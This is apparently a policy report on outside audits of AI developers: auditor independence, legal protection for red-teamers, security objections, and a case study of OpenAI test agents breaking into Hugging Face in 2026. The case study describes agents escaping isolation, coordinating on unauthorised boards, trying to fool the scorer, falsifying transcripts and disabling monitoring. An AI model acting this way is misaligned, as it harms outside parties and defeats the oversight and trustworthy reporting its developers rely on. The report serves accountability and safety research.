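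Auditors need computing power, and testing an agent on long tasks uses a lot of it. OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing and supply the devices, and it lets the group use some of OpenAI's own tools. Auditors also need the right skills. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one of the conflicts of interest common when developers commission and pay evaluators. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, but a company could interpret them too broadly to keep out a critic. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it for money or operations.

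Goodfire's role at OpenAI is harder to call an audit. The company analyses what happens inside models, and its work will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Auditors can depend on a company socially as well as financially. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people whose books they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has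 over it.

METR's record is a partial answer to the complaint about ties. Twice in 2026, it told readers that Anthropic's evidence didn't justify the company's confidence, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But the ties remain, and outsiders can't see any criticisms they may have softened. The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. METR can publish a bad finding, but it can't stop a release, and it would have no way to regain access if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

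### Legal protection for people who test without an invitation

Many people test AI models as ordinary customers, without asking the developer. They risk losing their accounts and possibly being sued, because developers' terms of use generally forbid attempts to get around a model's safety measures. Testers have to make such attempts to learn whether the measures work.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. Developers would also promise not to suspend these testers' accounts, or at least to offer a fair way to appeal. The second promise may matter more in practice, because a company can close an account in seconds and the tester can't continue without one.

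US law gives these testers only partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it covers research into security flaws, so someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous medical advice might fall outside it. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The government refused in October 2024, reasoning that most of the obstacles came from companies' own rules rather than from that law.

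Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators they have given access. The evaluators must meet conditions such as leaving users' confidential data alone and following the company's procedure for reporting flaws. This protects invited evaluators who publish unwelcome findings, but does little for a customer who finds a problem unprompted.

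### What developers object to

Developers' most serious objection is security. Each person and organisation with access to a model gives thieves another way in, and auditors are attractive targets because they may hold several companies' secrets. METR (2026) describes two security incidents it had that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that staff had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

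Even grey-box access can reveal parts of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using details about output probabilities that any customer could obtain at the time. OpenAI and Google changed their services afterwards. The result is a good reason not to offer such details to every customer, but a weaker reason to refuse them to a few vetted auditors.

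Casper and colleagues suggested three kinds of protection: interfaces through which auditors can run white-box experiments without downloading the weights, work at the developer's premises, and contracts with legal penalties for leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly chosen on-site work, where embedded evaluators use company devices and the models never leave. This protects well against theft from an auditor's systems, though a dishonest or careless auditor could still leak what they remember. The drawback is that the developer controls the building, the equipment and who is allowed in.

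Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the auditor has to publish something. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it can't share. The usual answer is to let the auditor see everything relevant and publish conclusions, with a description of whatever the company removed. This depends on the company removing no more than necessary, which outsiders can't judge. A regulator or another neutral party could check the cuts against the full version. California's safety law already requires developers to keep unredacted copies of the reports they publish, so a similar duty for audits would be a small change.

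Anthropic also defends secrecy on safety grounds, saying that some information would help other developers speed up. This conflicts with Cotra's argument that companies need to see each other's methods in detail before they can agree on standards, but each argument can hold for different information. Knowing how a company catches misbehaving agents would help rivals be safer, while knowing how it doubled the pace of its research would mostly help them go faster. An agreement between auditor and developer could set a stronger presumption in favour of publishing safety methods like the former.

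Only some audits raise concerns about user privacy. An auditor studying how customers use a chatbot needs real conversations, but one studying whether a company's agents misbehave at work can read logs of internal use, which contain no customers' chats. Transluce, for example, will get transcripts from training and test runs. If an auditor needs customers' conversations, the company can draw a random sample and remove identifying details, as OpenAI had to do with 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the newspapers' copyright case. The auditor could also run the analysis on the company's machines and take away only the totals.

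### Audit questions and where to look

The table lists questions an auditor of a frontier developer might have to answer. Public records help answer about half of them.

| Audit question | Access needed | Does a public record help? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model help someone to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon? | Black-box, before release and with safety filters off; white-box to check for knowledge hidden by refusals | Little; mostly the developer's own published test results |
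| How often does it give a rare dangerous answer? | Grey-box, or a very large number of queries | No |
| Does it hide an aim, or behave better when it recognises a test? | White-box, raw chains of thought and training data | No |
| What data did the developer train it on? | Training data and the records of how staff collected it | Yes, in part: copyright rulings and the EU's training summaries |
| How much computing power did training use? | Company records | Only roughly: permits, satellite images and investor filings show capacity, not use |
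| Have models misbehaved inside the company? | Logs of internal use, incident reports and staff | Rarely: an occasional lawsuit, and anonymised yearly summaries in California from 2027 |
| Does the company's monitoring cover every use of its agents? | The monitoring systems, logs, staff, and permission to try to evade them | No |
| Did the company follow its own safety policy before a release? | Dated internal documents and interviews with staff | In part: the published policy shows what to check, and testimony may emerge years later |
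| Who can stop a release? | Company rules, board papers and interviews with directors | Yes, for the formal powers, if the company has filed to sell shares |
| Does the auditor depend on the developer? | The auditor's contracts, funding and staff interests | In part: grant databases and the auditor's own disclosures |

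## How much of one AI incident could public records have shown?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from the outside world and from one another.

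By mid-November the two companies, outside investigators, journalists and a state attorney general had all published accounts of the attack, so an outsider can compare what each was able to find out.

### How the story came out

- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed that an AI-powered attacker had breached its systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.
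- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes Sam Altman calling it "a significant security incident".
- By 29 July: Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- By 4 August: Fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep all its records of the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).
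- Early August: OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. It said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the breach of OpenAI's own systems had continued after 13 July.
- 24 August: Alabama announced a subpoena in Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).
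- 26 August: OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published the results of an independent investigation.
- 30 September: California, which had opened a formal investigation in August, announced that it had served a subpoena too (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).
- 16 November: California sued OpenAI.

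The accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to PYMNTS's summary of OpenAI's first post, OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems before the two teams connected. California's lawsuit says OpenAI claims to have realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff noticed something odd without understanding it. Emails between the two companies would probably settle the question.

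Accounts of how long the attack lasted also vary. California says about two and a half days, Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says roughly four and a half, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) says six. California's figure fits the investigators' dates for the attack on Hugging Face itself. The longer figures probably include some of the agents' earlier activity.

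### Who established each fact

| Fact | Who established it | What they could see | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own systems | 3 |
| OpenAI's models did it | OpenAI | Its own records | 8 |
| About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood Research | Agents' messages and transcripts, and OpenAI staff | 44 |
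| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | METR and Redwood Research | The agents' raw reasoning | 44 |
| How the safeguards failed | OpenAI, with no outside check of its full account | Its own investigation | 44 |

The Washington Examiner notes that before the August investigation, people thought one or two agents had carried out the attack. The much larger figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

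The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of intrusion, so the sample would contain mostly attackers and could not show how many agents had talked to one another without joining an attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anything.

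The fuller data also corrected the investigators' assumption that a recurring term in the agents' messages meant a phase of some joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name.

The investigators' figures are approximate. OpenAI supplied every dataset, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of words, so AI agents did much of the reading, and their judgement was worse than that of human researchers. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in the test.

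Early reports of the motive were at best incomplete. The Decoder wrote in July that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's makers had not intended.

The agents' reasoning and the order of events both support this conclusion. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, so they had little need to steal them. They were afraid that the scorer would check how they had got the answers and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

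*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary published the next day, lists other reasons that some agents had, including finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared credentials. Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The investigators found only cases that were small experiments, but could not rule out larger ones. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning, which is some evidence that they wrote it candidly.

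Readers of the public report can only partly check the motive. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30 word for word, and they had to paraphrase some of the others.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They also say that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell how much this softened the wording.

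Outsiders know the least about the safeguards. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the models and their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for one of them, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. The agreement excluded questions about how well the safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread and how well OpenAI had investigated it.

In its own technical report, OpenAI says that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them, and it promises tighter network security, more monitoring of models' reasoning and a central process for handling incidents. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out the same day that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

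In October, about three months after the attack, researchers from METR and Redwood Research gave independent evidence about one safeguard when they reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### What records alone could have shown

If OpenAI had not invited anyone in, the first relevant public records would still have appeared within weeks, because state officials published them. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) posted its subpoena, which orders OpenAI to produce documents under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. But a subpoena shows only what officials want to know. Officials were also reacting to announcements by the two companies, and if both had kept quiet, the attorneys general might not have known to ask questions.

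A freedom of information request would have been slower. Someone could have asked NIST on 21 July for any messages OpenAI sent the US government's AI testing body about the attack. If NIST held any and took its median time for simple requests that produce records, they would have arrived around 20 October. At its median for complex requests, they would arrive in late August 2027, a year after the independent investigation. The UK's technology department would have had to answer a similar request by 18 August, but it could have refused on grounds of confidentiality or security.

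Even a prompt and full release of records would probably have left out the most important facts. OpenAI had little reason to send any agency 1,300 transcripts of its agents' reasoning. An email to officials might have given the date of the attack and the name of a model. It could hardly have given the number of agents, because OpenAI's understanding of the attack was still changing while the investigators were there.

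According to California, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with published information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, even someone who obtained all those answers would have learned little more than a careful newspaper reader could.

OpenAI might not have had to file an incident report under California's AI safety law either. Nobody has reported a death or injury from this attack, and the law covers a model deceiving its developer only if this happens outside a test. The state could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's systems. Either way, the public would see only the state's anonymised yearly summary. The securities rule on reporting cybersecurity incidents did not apply because OpenAI isn't publicly traded.

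Contract and grant databases would have added some background, though neither has a field for hacking incidents. Contract records can show which agencies had bought from OpenAI and might need to check their own systems. Grant records can show whether public money helped pay for the benchmark and who funds the investigators.

A lawsuit could have produced sworn evidence, but only if someone sued. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, cooperated with OpenAI on its account of the attack. The state sued 126 days after the attack ended, which is quick for a lawsuit but almost three times as long as the independent investigation took to appear.

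### What is new in California's complaint

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning the state believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge.

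Most of the account of the attack in California's complaint against OpenAI was already public. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint gives the same figures as the August investigation, 1,200 and 700 agents.

| Allegation | Where it comes from | New in November? |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face | The August reports | No |
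| Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's Black Hat talk | No |
| Internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | A disclosure by OpenAI in early October | No |
| Agents attacked other outside targets, including foreign government health databases | Findings by "OpenAI and third parties" | Probably not |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing | What OpenAI told the attorney general's office | Yes |
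| OpenAI gave thin answers to subpoenas | The office's own dealings with OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI broke its own policies and ignored or missed warning signs | The introduction names no source | Unclear |

The figure of 80 is the most important addition. It came from OpenAI, which had no reason to exaggerate, and the state obtained it while investigating with subpoena powers. But it is hard to interpret because the complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, which might include both an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website and another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Headwaters Wire also notes that the figure is "over 80" in the complaint and "at least 80" in the state's press release. The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, but METR may have counted differently.

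CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major lab had identified. If the two sides argue over the subpoenas in court, their filings should show what the state asked for and what it got.

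Published facts partly support the claim about warning signs. OpenAI told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, eleven days before the July test began. It has also said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in May. Neither fact shows that any employee saw these signs in time. That matters to the state's case because the state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them anyway.

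California can also judge OpenAI against a binding agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under this agreement. It required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Probably only internal documents would show whether the committee had reviewed the unreleased model that did most of the hacking.

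### What a lawsuit could reach that the investigators could not

An invited investigator works within terms the company accepts. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, who took part voluntarily. California's lawyers could question managers under oath about what they knew in May and June. They could also demand the full list of 80 incidents, the monitoring team's budget and staffing, and any internal warnings about the test environment. Hugging Face would probably have to hand over its logs and emails if either side subpoenaed them.

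The lawsuit could even give outsiders access to the main model. The investigators couldn't query it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. A judge could order OpenAI to preserve the model and might let experts test it in a secure setting. Those tests would help show whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which was outside the investigators' remit. But a judge might also decide that switching the model back on was too dangerous.

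In a lawsuit, OpenAI would have less control over what the public sees. It could cut anything non-public from the investigators' report, but under California's court rules, a judge can generally seal a filing only if an overriding interest in secrecy outweighs the public's right to see it. A protective order would still hide most of what OpenAI hands over.

If this case took as long as the one that revealed Meta's messages about pirated books, internal documents would become public around May 2028. The attorney general might reasonably settle before then, accepting new safeguards and a penalty without a trial. The public would then see the terms of the settlement but perhaps not the evidence behind it.

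Lawsuits may also make invited investigations rarer. OpenAI invited outside investigators, who counted 700 attacking agents, and less than three months later the same figure appeared in a complaint against the company. Another developer's lawyers could conclude that inviting nobody is safer. OpenAI does not seem to have drawn that conclusion, since it announced its embedded assessments in November, the month California sued.

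The same problem affects METR's proposal, described by The Decoder, that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents misbehave and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Such a log would have let OpenAI answer California's questions quickly. But a plaintiff's lawyer would request it before any other document, so a company that fears being sued has a reason not to keep one unless the law requires it.
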